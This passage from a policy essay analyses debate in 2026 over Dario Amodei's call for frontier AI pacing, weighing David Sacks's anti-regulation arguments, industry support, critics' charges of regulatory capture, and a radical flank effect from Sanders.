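Sacks then used the pro-innovation case for safety to argue against regulation. He argued that businesses avoid unpredictable models and that a damaging cyberattack would expose a developer to enormous lawsuits. After the Hugging Face attack, he said, it was "simply good business" to give up some power for reliability. Amodei himself has said that customers want models they can control. If safety is profitable, Sacks could reasonably ask why anyone needs a law to require it.

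This is the best evidence in the episode for the critics' growth charge. An advocate who has argued mainly that safety is profitable has already argued half of Sacks's case. To answer him, she has to discuss unprofitable safety measures, such as holding back a lucrative model for a year, and harms so large that no company could compensate the victims.

Amodei did make part of this reply in November, when he wrote that liability alone is not enough to ensure safety and that complying with a new law should not protect companies from being sued. Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would override product liability, and Amodei's position removed that objection. It did not remove Sacks's objection that developers wanted an exemption from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". Amodei's second step does need something like that exemption, because competitors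 who agree to limit what they build may be breaking the law even if their motive is safety.

### What did the moderate wording win?

The wording worked well inside the industry. Altman, Hassabis and Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, all backed Amodei's call in September, according to The Tribune's *If they can't do it, step aside*. Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that by December OpenAI was allowing some form of embedded evaluator and had proposed a measure of its base models' progress that could help with pacing. A demand for a pause would have had little chance of winning such support from companies, though some of these executives may have liked pacing because it committed them to so little.

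It won much less from the administration. Sacks opposed an industry-wide slowdown but told an interviewer that transparency and audit standards were a good idea if the auditors had no ties to AI companies, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg report. The White House Accord followed two weeks later, with an unenforceable promise of outside auditors. The dilution charge predicts almost exactly this result, in which a request for slower development ends in transparency and voluntary pledges. But Amodei asked for more than that, and the officials diluted his request.

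Other people Amodei might have hoped to reassure were no more impressed. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, written for a conservative website, Bolt (2026) sided with Sacks and treated the plan as regulatory capture. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, complained that Amodei had worried about aligning AI but not the officials who would have the power to switch it off. He also thought that rules only large companies could afford to follow would keep out their competitors. Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier developers, which spares small companies now but might discourage them from growing.

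Venkatesh Rao's essay *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) tries to win accelerationists over on their own terms, with the tagline "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". Readers convinced by that slogan would support slowing down as long as they expected it to speed up AI later, and would have no reason to support Lifland's many years of slowdown.

Sanders may have helped Amodei more than Amodei's own reassurances did. When Sacks told the companies to go ahead, he said pacing would leave room for "a more intelligent conversation about regulation" than Sanders's wish to shut everything down. This is a small example of a radical flank effect, in which a more extreme demand makes a moderate one easier to accept. Sacks disliked both demands, and the contrast moved him only as far as accepting a voluntary slowdown, which he had no power to prevent.

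Trump, by contrast, called even a modest slowdown treachery, as harsh a response as he could have given to a ban. Advocates can't know how he would have treated a blunter proposal, but they gain little by asking such an official for less. Amodei seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In September he asked mainly for cooperation between companies and governments, and in November, after Trump had refused to slow down, he asked for a law that would let the government stop his own company from training a model.
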